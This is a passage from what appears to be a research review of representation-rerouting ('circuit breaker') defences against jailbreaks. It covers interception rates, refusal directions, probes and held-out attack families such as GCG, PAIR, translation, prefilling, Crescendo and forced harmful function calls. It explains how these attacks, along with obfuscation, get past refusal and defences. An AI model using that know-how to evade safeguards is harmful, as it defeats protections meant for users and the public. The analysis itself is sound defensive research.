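Suppose the original model gives harmful replies to 60 of 100 prompts and the rerouted model to 20. If all 20 are among the original 60, the defence intercepted 40 of 60, or 67%. If 10 of the 20 are prompts the original model handled safely, the defence intercepted 50 of 60, or 83%, but also caused 10 new failures. The two models' ASRs are the same in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires comparing the models' replies to each prompt.

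Many attacks make this pairing impossible. GCG, for example, optimises its suffix for a particular model, so running it separately on each model produces different prompts. The tester can check whether the attack still obtains the same forbidden content, but not whether the defence stopped the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat these as two separate measurements and add a third, what an attacker achieves against the whole deployed system. They show that none of the three can substitute for another.

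Repeating an attack also introduces noise. When the same search was run twice against undefended Vicuna, the outcomes had an average correlation of 0.62, and the attack success rate (ASR) was about 74%. These figures imply that about 10% of the requests that succeeded in one run would fail in the next (0.26 × 0.38). A tester who added a defence before the second run would therefore measure about 10% interception even if the defence had no effect.

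In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested RR against Crescendo, an attack that approaches a forbidden subject gradually over a conversation. An attacker model held new conversations with Llama 3 for each condition, with and without RR. ASR was 64.2% without RR and 54.2% with it, an apparent interception rate of only 16%. For one request about firearms, ASR rose from 52.9% to 62.5% with RR, which would mean a negative interception rate. With 20 attempts per request, that rise may well be due to chance. The overall result is still strong evidence that RR offered little protection against this attack, but it does not give an exact interception rate.

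A full test of RR should include both fixed prompts, to show how the defence affects a given attack, and a new search, to show how well an attacker can do against the changed model.

### The argument as five premises

The case for one defence that stops every attack depends on five premises:

1. Every harmful output passes through a representation of harmful content.
2. That representation is the same whichever attack elicited the output.
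3. The defence's training data cover it.
4. The defence reads or disrupts it before the harmful content is out.
5. An attacker cannot get the model to produce the output without it.

The conclusion nearly follows, but it also requires that rerouting remove the model's ability to give the harmful answer, not just make the answer less fluent. With that added, premises 1 to 4 would be enough for the attacks they describe. Premise 5 extends the conclusion to attacks that nobody has tried. If premise 1 were read as covering every possible input, premise 5 would be unnecessary, but tests on known attacks could then never establish premise 1.

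Representations count as "the same" in premise 2 if the defence responds to them in the same way. They don't have to be identical vectors, since different prompts almost always produce different vectors. For example, a probe that flags any representation whose first entry exceeds 2 will flag both (3, 0) and (3, 5), but not (1, 5). The first two count as the same for this probe even though they are far apart. If a defence succeeded only because its training data happened to cover several different representations, there would be less reason to expect it to stop the next attack.

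In practice, each premise may hold most of the time but not always. If each of the first four held in 97% of the cases where the earlier ones did, the defence could intercept at most 89% of harmful outputs.

| Premise that fails | How it could fail | Readings that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every harmful output has a harmful representation | The answer looks ordinary and does harm only because of who receives it | Uniform interception; held-out success for families that exploit this; adaptive robustness |
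| 2. The representation is the same across attacks | One family leads to a representation outside the region where the defence responds | Uniform interception; held-out success for that family; adaptive robustness if attackers can use it |
| 3. The training data cover it | The data omit a type of harm | Held-out success, uniform interception and adaptive robustness for that type of harm |
| 4. The defence acts in time | The harmful part is a single word or number at the start of the reply | Uniform interception; held-out success for families that produce such replies; adaptive robustness |
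| 5. No other route exists | An attacker who knows the defence finds a route it does not cover | Adaptive robustness, even if the other readings hold for known attacks |

Attack-free construction does not appear in the last column because no test result can change how the developers built the defence.

There is already some evidence against premise 2. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the model represented the same reply as more benign after a Crescendo conversation than after a direct request, and in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) probes often failed on attack types left out of their training data. Premise 3 concerns the content rather than the attack. When Zou and colleagues extended RR to models that read images and to agents that call external functions, they added harmful examples of each kind to the training data. ASR fell from 91.0% to 14.3% under an optimised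 image attack, and from 82% to 14% when they forced the agent to begin with a function call. These large reductions do not show that examples of harmful text alone would have covered harmful actions.

Each attack succeeds on a different mixture of requests, so a gap in the training data can also be mistaken for a difference between attacks. Comparisons between attack families should therefore use the same requests for each.

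### What would refute the claim

One attack family is enough to refute uniform interception. Without the defence, it must produce harmful outputs often enough to measure $d$, and its interception rate must be lower than the other families' rates by more than chance can explain. The harmful content must also fall within the claim's scope, so something like an ordinary code review would not count.

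Zou and colleagues limited their original claim to single-turn conversations, so Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, may not refute it. But Bullwinkel and colleagues took five successful Crescendo conversations and put each into a single user message, including the model's earlier replies. The model represented the final answer almost as it had in the original conversation, and the attack generally still worked. This makes the distinction between single-turn and multi-turn attacks seem less meaningful.

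They do not consider the single-message version a practical attack, because the attacker has to write the model's earlier replies. But Zou and colleagues' argument covers any attack that can elicit the output, and their tests included an attack on input vectors that they called unrealistically strong. The five conversations are therefore a serious counterexample to the general argument. They cannot be used to estimate an interception rate, because the researchers chose only conversations in which the attack succeeded.

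No finite number of successes could prove the claim, because the next family of attacks may be different. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack includes an 8-billion-parameter classifier that reads text, not representations. It blocked between 96% and 98% of prompts in each of their three attack classes, which looked much closer to uniform interception than the middle-layer probe's results. They then tried an attacker model that rewrites its own prompts, with a thirtieth of the search budget. Its attacks got past the classifier 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the fluent search.

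If new attack families were random draws from a fixed population, a defence that stopped ten in a row could still fail on about a quarter of that population. Real attackers instead look for the families that work. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing cannot prove a defence robust and that the best possible result is a serious but failed attempt to break it.

Evidence can support a narrower claim, such as this invented one:

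> A defence is built without using translations, role play or optimised suffixes. On two named models, it intercepts at least 80% of the harmful outputs from each of these attack families, for single-turn requests in six named areas of harm. The models refuse at most 3% more harmless requests than before. The attackers do not know about the defence.

The claim needs to name the models, because the middle-layer probe blocked none of the fluent prompts on Vicuna but 49% on Llama 2. The definition of an attack family also matters. For Mistral with RR, apparent interception is 79% for "translation" as a whole but ranges from 44% to 87% between languages.

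Zou and colleagues' results support a claim of this kind. For each of their nine attacks, RR reduced ASR by at least 66% on Mistral and at least 60% on Llama 3. On both models, the reduction was smallest for PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly revises its request. These reductions are substantial and cover quite different attacks, but they vary in size and were not measured against attackers who designed their methods around RR.

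### Useful without adaptive robustness

The defenders' best reply is to concede that RR isn't robust to adaptive attacks and compare it with the alternatives. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% ASR against circuit breakers with an attack that adapts to its target. But many people who try to jailbreak a model reuse prompts they have found, and a defence that stops most of those prompts is useful. RR also compares well with adversarial training. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the highest ASR against Mistral with RR was 23.3%, about a third of the highest against R2D2, which was adversarially trained.

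Developers of deployed systems have practical reasons to accept this trade-off. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as language-model classifiers did, using a fraction of the compute. No method was best under every change in the test data, and adversarial attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider text-based detectors useful, within limits, because they block unsophisticated attackers.

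This reply makes a convincing case for using RR, but it replaces "attack-agnostic" with the comparative claim that RR generalises better than adversarial training. The existing evidence favours that claim but doesn't settle it, because R2D2 started from a different model. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same starting model and compare them on the same requests and held-out attack families, at equal rates of over-refusal.

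The benefit may also be temporary, because once a skilled attacker publishes a prompt that works, people who could not have designed it can copy it. For the most dangerous content, a single successful answer may be enough to cause the harm, so a high interception rate against attackers who do not adapt is much less reassuring than it is for everyday misuse.

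## Testing whether different attacks lead to the same representation

Premise 2 is that harmful content has the same representation whichever attack elicited it. Since 2024, several studies have tested something close to this. Their results seem to conflict, but they did not all measure the same thing. A model may represent that a request is harmful, that it should refuse, or that the text it is writing is harmful. Zou and colleagues' argument depends on the representation of harmful text being shared across attacks, but most of the evidence concerns requests and refusals.

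### Harmful requests, refusals and harmful replies

Zhao and colleagues separated the representation of harm from that of refusal by examining the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests they had accepted and harmless requests they had refused. They checked whether each mistake's representation was closer to those of refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the accepted harmful requests mostly lay near the refused harmful ones in all three models, so the representations there tracked harm. At the last formatting token before the reply, the pattern reversed, and the representations tracked the decision to accept or refuse.

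Two further experiments support the distinction. When the researchers asked a model whether a harmful request could cause harm, moving its representations against the harmfulness direction changed its answer to no, while moving them against the refusal direction did not. They also fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but the position of those requests on the harmfulness measure hardly changed.

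Models that read images show a similar separation. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared harmless prompts, harmful prompts that the model refused, and harmful prompts that it answered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the direction of greatest variation in the model's representations separated harmless prompts from both harmful groups, and the next direction separated refusals from jailbreaks. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about legality or safety.

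Both studies measured the representation before the reply or at its start, not later in a harmful answer, such as at the fiftieth word.

### Cosines between directions

The simplest way to test whether attacks lead to the same representation is to run the same harmful requests with and without each attack. A tester records the model's representations at one layer and token position, averages the differences between the two versions to get one direction per attack family, and computes the cosine similarity between each pair of directions.

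Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, did this with four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and computed a direction for each type that worked well. The cosines between these directions were all positive, and most were between 0.4 and 0.6. They considered the directions quite similar and took this as a sign of a common mechanism.

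*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The cosines between them were again typically 0.4 to 0.6, but this study describes many of the directions as substantially dissimilar, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

Either description is defensible. Suppose one direction is (1, 1, 0) and another is (1, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.5 because they share the first entry and differ in the others. A defence that read only the first entry would respond equally to both, but one fitted to the whole of the first direction would respond half as strongly to the second. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.5 is far above chance but also far below 1, the cosine of identical directions.

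Cosine similarity also can't show what the shared part represents. Nearly all the jailbreaks Ball and colleagues compared add text to the request, often in the form of instructions, so some of the similarity may come from the prompts being longer and containing more instructions. Adding the same text to harmless requests and subtracting the resulting change in the representations would remove that effect.

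A low cosine doesn't prove separate mechanisms either. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found cones of directions that control refusal. In two dimensions, such a cone could contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and every mixture with positive weights. The cosine between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero, yet adding either would make the model refuse.

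### Removing or adding a direction

Intervening on the model shows whether a direction affects its behaviour. To remove a direction $\hat r$ of length 1 from a representation $x$, a researcher subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

If $x$ is (5, 5) and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8), the part of $x$ along $\hat r$ has length 7. Subtracting that part, 7 × (0.6, 0.8), leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to $\hat r$. If a direction represents refusal, removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

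Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that mediates refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and chose the most effective one on a separate validation set. Removing it at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, including a question about the benefits of yoga. Their preliminary analysis suggests that optimised-suffix attacks suppress the same direction.

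Some of Llama 2's refusals seem to depend on something other than the direction. When Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction from Llama 2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) but only 22.6% with it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

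Wollschläger and colleagues identified several refusal directions that work independently, which offers a possible explanation. Removing one direction at an early layer can change another at a later layer even if the two are perpendicular, so they counted directions as independent only if intervening on one left the other's effect on the model intact.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reconciles part of this disagreement. Steering along each of its 11 directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones, but removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. Its analysis of smaller features suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a core, and that each also has its own features, which mainly affect the style of the refusal. This resembles the pair (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the first entry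 is the shared core.

The data used to find a direction also affect what it represents. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless requests, which differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, and checks the direction by adding and removing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that the single-direction result was first shown in English. A direction found in English may not control refusal equally well in other languages, so the intervention has to be repeated for translated attacks.

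### Using one attack's direction against another

Ball and colleagues tested whether a direction taken from one attack family works against a different family, which none of these interventions does. They took 20 successful examples of each type of jailbreak, scaled the directions for all the types to the same length, and subtracted each direction in turn. On average, between 0% and 14% of the jailbreaks still succeeded, depending on the direction and the model, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random direction of the same length. The direction for GCG suffixes reduced success to zero in all three models for which they had computed one.

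These large effects across quite different attacks are good evidence that the attacks have something in common. But subtracting an attack's direction pushes the representation back towards that of the request without the attack, which these models usually refuse. The shared component could therefore be the suppression of refusal. The experiment also used only successful jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often the same subtraction would make the model refuse harmless requests.

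Ball and colleagues also measured whether jailbreaks weakened the model's representation of a request as harmful. Most of the effective ones did, but the size of the drop didn't match the success rate. One role-play jailbreak succeeded 96.9% of the time on Qwen 14B with a comparatively small drop. They took this measurement at the end-of-instruction tag, where Zhao and colleagues later found that the representation mostly encodes refusal. When Ball and colleagues instead used a harmfulness direction averaged over all tokens, the drop was smaller in three of the four models, so part of the original drop was probably a loss of refusal.

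Wei and colleagues ran a more controlled version for image-based jailbreaks. They used only harmful prompts and took the direction from the average refused prompt to the average successful jailbreak, so it mainly captures the change from refusing to answering. For LLaVA, removing this direction reduced ASR on one dataset from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing a random direction left it at 84.2%. Adding the direction to prompts the model had refused turned 68% to 80% of them into successful jailbreaks.

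They then tested whether the direction transferred. When they estimated it from one of the other two datasets, ASR changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. When they estimated it from one category of harm, such as self-harm, and tested it on the other four, average ASR was within 1.8 points of the result with the original direction. Both results are impressive, but they show transfer to new prompts and new subjects under the same kind of attack. They support premise 3, that the training data cover the relevant content, more than they support premise 2.

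The tests on other attacks are more relevant to premise 2. Wei and colleagues applied the same direction, taken from openly harmful prompts, to five adversarial attacks, three of them variants of one method, and to prompts whose harmful meaning is only in the image. The table gives the apparent interception rates.

| Model | Five adversarial attacks | Harm only in the image, HADES | Harm only in the image, MM-SafetyBench |
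|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83–87% | 47% | 72% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 90–96% | 86% | 79% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 58–87% | 95% | 74% |

On LLaVA, the method intercepted the five attacks at nearly the same rate. The rate was lower when the text no longer stated the harmful request, at 72% on MM-SafetyBench and 47% on HADES. On InternVL, the rate varied between the five attacks. The method measures the shift that an image causes, so it does not cover text-only jailbreaks.

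### Probes trained on one family and tested on another

Testers can use probes to check, without changing the model's behaviour, whether different attacks lead to the same representation. For a full comparison, they train one probe on each attack family and test it on every family. The results form a matrix with training families in the rows and test families in the columns. Accuracy should be high throughout if the families share a representation, but only on the diagonal if each has its own. A probe trained on a varied family might also work on a narrow one even if a probe trained on the narrow family fails on the varied one. Averaging the accuracies would hide this difference.

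Each attack family needs harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper, because otherwise a probe can score well just by detecting the wrapper. Even with matched wrappers, a low score shows only that this type of probe found no feature that transfers between families, and a more flexible probe might find one.

Latent Guard, a detector built by Zhao and colleagues, provides one row of such a matrix. It compares a request with the average of 100 harmful examples and the average of 100 harmless ones, none of which are jailbreaks. They tested it on prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model, so its detection rates are close to interception rates.

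| Model | Optimised suffixes | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

The representation of a harmful request clearly carries over to suffixes, and to templates in two of the models. Persuasion weakens it in all three, perhaps because it rewrites the request itself, which a suffix leaves readable. Some of the signal still survives persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a classifier that reads the text, detected only 0%, 6.8% and 17.8% of the same persuasive prompts. Among harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, Latent Guard mistook none for harmful on Llama 2 and about 21% on Llama 3.

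*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* provides the main evidence against a shared representation. It covers 35 attacks, 300 harmful requests and five models, and its probes read the last token of a prompt to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. When training and test data contained the same attacks, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Probes trained on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested on the one left out typically had a mean accuracy below 70%. Many of them did worse than guessing, and only a small portion exceeded 80%. Probes transferred better only on Ministral 8B, a model without explicit safety fine-tuning.

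This result concerns only a probe's ability to predict which attempts will get past the model's refusal. Recognising harm would not help the probe, because every prompt in the data asks for something harmful. Different attacks could succeed for different reasons even if the model represented the harmful request in the same way each time.

Accuracy may also understate how well a probe transfers. Suppose a probe scores successful prompts from a new family at 0.9 and unsuccessful ones at 0.7. It ranks every successful prompt above every unsuccessful one, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it labels them all as successes, so its accuracy on a balanced set is 50%. The study acknowledges that universal features may exist in a form its probes can't capture.

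The result is compatible with what Ball and colleagues found, because reversing an attack's average shift can restore refusal even if nobody can predict which individual prompts would have succeeded. The two studies also used different models, and either result might change if tested on the other study's models.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* seems to offer stronger evidence that different attacks lead to the same representation. In eight models, classifiers reliably separated jailbreak prompts from benign ones at early layers. These included base models with no refusal training, a Llama model with its refusal behaviour removed, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. Since the separation appears even without refusal training, it can't depend on the decision to refuse.

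The result may depend on style, however, because the jailbreaks are mostly persona and role-play prompts, which read differently from ordinary requests. A classifier could separate the two at an early layer without any representation of harm. The study also leaves optimised attacks to future work, so it can't show that other families of attack lead to the same representation.

Good separation also didn't guarantee that the researchers could stop every jailbreak. On the Llama model without refusal, they skipped the layers that their classifiers associated most strongly with jailbreaks. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94 of 100 benign prompts. Most of the 22 remaining jailbreaks were persona or role-play prompts, a type included in the training data.

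### Which representation is shared

The evidence that different attacks affect the same representation is strongest for refusal. In many models, a small number of directions have a large effect on refusal, and reversing the shift that one attack causes often stops another attack. The overlap is only partial, because some of the representation varies with the attack or the kind of refusal. The overlap also helps attackers as much as defenders, because different jailbreaks can succeed by suppressing the same representation.

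Attacks affect the representation of a harmful request less consistently. Optimised suffixes generally preserve it, but persuasion weakens it, and templates weaken it in one model. Detectors that read the prompt can therefore generalise to some attack families but not all.

There is much less evidence on whether different attacks share a representation of harmful replies, which is the form of sharing the 2024 argument needs. Zou and colleagues' reply probe intercepted some attacks more often than others, but the attacks also succeeded on different requests, which may explain the difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues' Crescendo experiment is more direct evidence against premise 2 because it compared representations of the same reply, but it tested only one attack.

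### Holding the reply fixed

Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison could be extended into a general test by placing the same reply after many different attacks and measuring how its representation changes. The tester supplies the reply, so the attack doesn't have to succeed. Because the reply's words are identical each time, any difference in the representation at its tokens must come from the context.

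Let $h_{ar}$ be the average representation of reply $r$ after attack $a$, at one layer. It can be split into four parts:

$$h_{ar} = \mu + \alpha_a + \gamma_r + \delta_{ar}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_a$ is the effect of the attack, and $\gamma_r$ is the effect of the reply's content. The last term, $\delta_{ar}$, is the interaction, meaning the extent to which an attack changes some replies differently from others. With $A$ attacks and $R$ replies in every combination, the total variation divides exactly:

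$$\sum_{a,r}\lVert h_{ar}-\mu\rVert^2 = R\sum_a\lVert\alpha_a\rVert^2 + A\sum_r\lVert\gamma_r\rVert^2 + \sum_{a,r}\lVert\delta_{ar}\rVert^2$$

An invented example with one harmful and one harmless reply shows how to read the result.

| | Harmful reply | Harmless reply |
|---|---|---|
| After role play | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| After persuasion | (4, 3) | (0, 3) |

The attack accounts for 20% of the variation and the content for 80%, with no interaction. A probe that flags any representation whose first entry is above 2 works after both attacks, because switching between them changes only the second entry. If the harmful reply after persuasion is instead represented as (1, 3), the attack and the content each account for about 42% of the variation and their interaction for 15%. The probe then misses that reply, because its first entry is below 2.

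The attack's share of the variation is therefore not enough to judge the premise. An attack can change the representation a great deal in ways that the defence ignores. A tester should also report the gap between harmful and harmless replies along the direction that the defence reads:

$$g_a = w^{\top}\bigl(\bar h_{a,\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{a,\text{harmless}}\bigr)$$

where $w$ contains the probe's weights. In the changed example, the gap is 4 after role play and 1 after persuasion. Premise 2 would fail for that probe if an attack family reduced the gap so far that harmful replies no longer crossed a threshold set without that family.

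The replies should cover several areas of harm, and each harmful reply needs a harmless one of similar length and style. Each attack family needs several phrasings so that the effect of the family can be separated from the effect of a single prompt. Long harmless contexts would show how much of the change comes from length alone. With eight families, five phrasings of each and 200 replies, the test would take 8,000 passes through the model, plus those for the controls.

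The tester also has to separate the effect of the reply from that of the request. If every harmful reply follows a harmful request, a probe might respond to traces of the request in the later tokens. The test set should therefore include harmful replies to harmless requests and harmless replies to harmful requests, all in the same wrapper. This would also help to show whether RR reacts only to harmful answers or partly to the requests before them. The tester should report results by position in the reply, because the context may matter most in the first few words, when a defence has the best chance to act in time.

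A supplied reply may be one that the model would never have written in that context. For example, a model that was about to refuse a bare harmful request might represent a forced harmful answer unusually, so the bare request is not a neutral baseline. The tester could repeat the test with replies that the model wrote under each attack, placing each reply after all the other attacks.

The design also leaves out attacks that change the form of the answer, such as getting it in another language or in code. Testing those requires the same content in several forms, so the wording can't stay fixed. Two attacks could also produce similar representations that affect the model differently. To test for this, a researcher could estimate the direction that separates harmful from harmless replies under one attack, remove it while the model answers under another, and check whether the model still gives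 a harmful answer.

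## Which attack families to hold out, and where failure is expected

Jailbreaks have hundreds of names, but many are versions of the same few ideas. A developer who trains a defence on one attack and tests it on another that uses the same idea may learn almost nothing about whether the defence generalises. Held-out families therefore have to differ from the training attacks in what they exploit. They should also test different premises of the argument, so that a failure helps explain what went wrong.

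### What makes two attacks one family

PAIR and TAP-T both use a language model to write natural-sounding versions of a forbidden request until one works. They organise their searches differently, but both work because refusal training covers harmful requests better in their usual wording than in other words. A defence trained on PAIR prompts would already have covered most of what TAP-T does, so TAP-T would not be a held-out family for it.

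The results fit this grouping. R2D2, the Mistral model trained against GCG suffixes, had its two highest ASRs on PAIR (59.9%) and TAP-T (68.7%). These two attacks also got past representation rerouting (RR) on Mistral most often.

A practical way to sort attacks into families is by what the attacker changes and why that helps. The attacker may change the wording of the request, the text around it, its language, the start of the reply, the earlier conversation or the model's internal vectors. By this rule, AutoDAN and PAIR belong to different families, although both produce prompts that read like ordinary language. AutoDAN searches for better jailbreak templates, which add text around the request and leave the request itself readable.

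An attack that combines two methods counts as held out only if the developers used neither. Families can also be too broad, as RR's uneven results on translated requests showed. The safer approach is to exclude broadly defined families from training and report results for each attack or language separately.

### The circuit-breaker results by attack

Zou and colleagues tested RR against nine attacks, which fall into six families if we count frames separately from rewordings. As before, "interception" in the table means apparent interception.

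| Attack | Family | Mistral, ASR without and with RR | Interception | Llama 3, ASR without and with RR | Interception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain request | 57.8% → 4.9% | 92% | 12.4% → 1.2% | 90% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Frame | 77.4% → 6.8% | 91% | 8.3% → 0.0% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | Frame | 93.4% → 0.0% | 100% | 3.7% → 0.0% | 100% |
| TAP-T | Rewording | 85.8% → 17.5% | 80% | 17.4% → 2.1% | 88% |
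| PAIR | Rewording | 69.5% → 23.3% | 66% | 18.7% → 7.5% | 60% |
| GCG | Optimised suffix | 88.7% → 11.2% | 87% | 44.5% → 2.5% | 94% |
| Six languages | Translation | 34.1% → 7.3% | 79% | 19.3% → 3.5% | 82% |
| Prefilling | Forced start | 95.0% → 4.9% | 95% | 84.9% → 3.3% | 96% |
| Optimised input vectors | Internal vectors | 92.1% → 15.7% | 83% | 80.4% → 9.6% | 88% |
| Steering away from refusal | Internal vectors | 73.7% → 6.2% | 92% | 91.2% → 8.7% | 90% |
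| Average | | 76.7% → 9.8% | 87% | 38.1% → 3.8% | 90% |

RR substantially reduced the success rate of every attack, but by different proportions. Rewordings got past it more often than frames and forced starts, which rarely did. Some of this variation may be noise. For example, AutoDAN succeeded on only 3.7% of requests against the original Llama 3, so RR's 100% interception of AutoDAN on that model is based on very few cases.

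Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, repeated three of these attacks against Llama 3 with RR. They measured ASRs of 0.4% for AutoDAN, 2.9% for GCG and 5.4% for PAIR, close to the original results.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival defence in *JPU*, retested RR with less favourable results. On Llama 3, RR reduced AutoDAN's ASR from 18.65% to 7.50%, an interception rate of 60%. They also built a changing mixture of 70,000 prompts from six jailbreak methods. RR reduced the mixture's ASR on Llama 3 only from 16.43% to 14.80%, and their own defence did only a little better, at 12.20%. On Llama 2, RR reduced the mixture's ASR from 21.15% to 11.15%, so its near-total failure on Llama 3 may not be typical.

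These figures suggest that AutoDAN's ASR of zero depended on the details of the test, but they don't overturn the original ones, because the two teams used different requests and Wang and colleagues had an interest in RR doing poorly. A single figure for a mixture of six methods also can't show which of them succeeded.

### Reworded and persuasive requests

Rewording mainly tests premise 2, that harmful content has the same representation whichever attack elicited it. A frame adds text around the request, but a rewording replaces the words from which the model would recognise it. If the claim is right, the defence should stop an answer containing the same dangerous information as often as it stops the answer to a plain request.

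RR intercepted at least 90% of the harmful answers to plain requests, but only 60% to 88% of those to reworded ones. Its low figures against PAIR could also be due to PAIR revising its prompts in response to the model under attack. RR did better against TAP-T, which reuses prompts that worked on other models. The gap between PAIR and TAP-T may therefore come from the feedback PAIR gets and not from the wording.

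*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* offers a comparison without such feedback. Its probes are meant to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. One test set is called "adaptive red teaming", but in the final version a language model disguised each request only once inside a narrative, with no information about the probe. A separate check confirmed that the model's reply was still harmful. The probe the paper selected for further experiments missed 8.58% of short, plainly worded attacks, 2.41% of requests combined with publicly known jailbreaks, and 42.46% of the narratives.

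This matches what Zhao and colleagues found with Latent Guard, which detected suffixes much more reliably than persuasive rewordings. Both results concern prompts, however. A defence applied to the answer could still detect harmful content even when the wording of the request no longer revealed it.

Rewording can also make a request milder. A harmless answer may then look like a successful jailbreak, or a defence that was right not to intervene may look as if it missed an attack. The tester therefore has to judge each answer against the original request.

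### Optimised suffixes

An optimised suffix exploits the fact that a model accepts a far larger range of inputs than developers used in safety training. The suffix leaves the request readable, so this should be one of the easier cases for premise 2. If the claim is true, the defences should intercept a high proportion of these attacks.

RR intercepted 87% of GCG's harmful outputs on Mistral and 94% on Llama 3. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, it intercepted about 60% on one set of requests and 47% on another, although GCG was much less effective there even without RR. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which generates many suffixes for each request, got past RR on none of 100 test requests but on 10 of 520 in a larger set. The paper suggests that these suffixes led to representations absent from RR's training data.

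A good result on suffixes says little about other families, as the case of R2D2 showed.

### Translation and encoding

These attacks exploit uneven training, since a model may understand a language or a way of disguising text that its safety training hardly covered. If the claim is right, a model that can answer a translated request will represent the harm in its answer much as it would in English. Premise 2 could fail here, and so could premise 3, because a defence may need examples in the other language before it responds to harm in that language.

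On Llama 3, RR's interception rate was 84% to 87% for Mandarin, Italian, Ukrainian and Thai, but only 69% for Guarani and 37% for Zulu. The Zulu figure is weak evidence, because the original model gave harmful answers to only 4.6% of requests in that language. On Mistral, Thai was a clear exception among the languages in which the attack worked reasonably often.

R2D2 had a lower ASR than RR on translated requests (4.7% against 7.3%), and the gap was wider in Thai (1.7% against 12.8%). This counts against the view that acting on representations always generalises better than adversarial training. R2D2's ASR may be lower because it had lost some of its ability to answer in other languages. A model that writes poor Thai will also write few harmful answers in Thai, so the tester should measure how well each model answers harmless requests in the same languages.

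Encoding is a harder case because the answer, like the prompt, may be in an unusual form. Li and colleagues asked professional testers to jailbreak four defended models by hand. Obfuscation, which buries harmful content among harmless words or symbols, worked against all four. Several testers thought that RR broke down at particular terms and that discussing the same subject in different words often got through. If they were right, the defence was responding partly to specific words and not only to the answer's meaning.

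### A forced start to the answer

Some services let the user supply the beginning of the model's reply. A model tends to continue consistently with what it appears to have written, so a compliant opening can carry it past the point where it would normally refuse. This makes premise 4 harder to satisfy, because the defence has to act after the answer has begun.

If the claim is right, RR should do well against prefilling, because it responds to harmful text and does not depend on refusal. Prefilling raised Llama 3's ASR from 12.4% to 84.9%, and RR brought it down to 3.3%, as predicted. R2D2, which relies on learned refusals, still had an ASR of 46.9% on Mistral.

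This family is closer to RR's training data than the others, though, because some of the examples for Llama 3 contained only the harmful answer, and a forced start puts the model in the middle of a compliant answer. The high figures are therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than they appear. The openings were also generic, and openings tailored to each request can be more effective.

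Agents have a version of this problem too, because some providers let users require that the reply begin with a named function call. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful function calls, involving actions such as fraud and harassment. Without RR, the agent complied with 58% of them when it could choose whether to make a call and 82% when it had to make one. With RR, it complied with 8% and 14%. A standing instruction to avoid harm reduced compliance less, to 29% when the call was optional and 78% when it was forced.

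The agent's score on a standard test of function calling rose slightly with RR, from 74.8 to 76.0, so it had not simply lost the ability to use functions. RR's training data included harmful function calls, so this was not a hard test of premise 3. Timing also matters more for function calls than for text, because a defence can interrupt a long harmful answer halfway through and still prevent most of the harm, whereas a single completed call may already have sent a message or transferred money.

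### Multi-turn conversations

A multi-turn attack builds a context in which the next harmful step looks like a natural continuation. The stated claim covers only single messages, but if the argument behind it is right, the defence should still detect the harmful answer when it appears.

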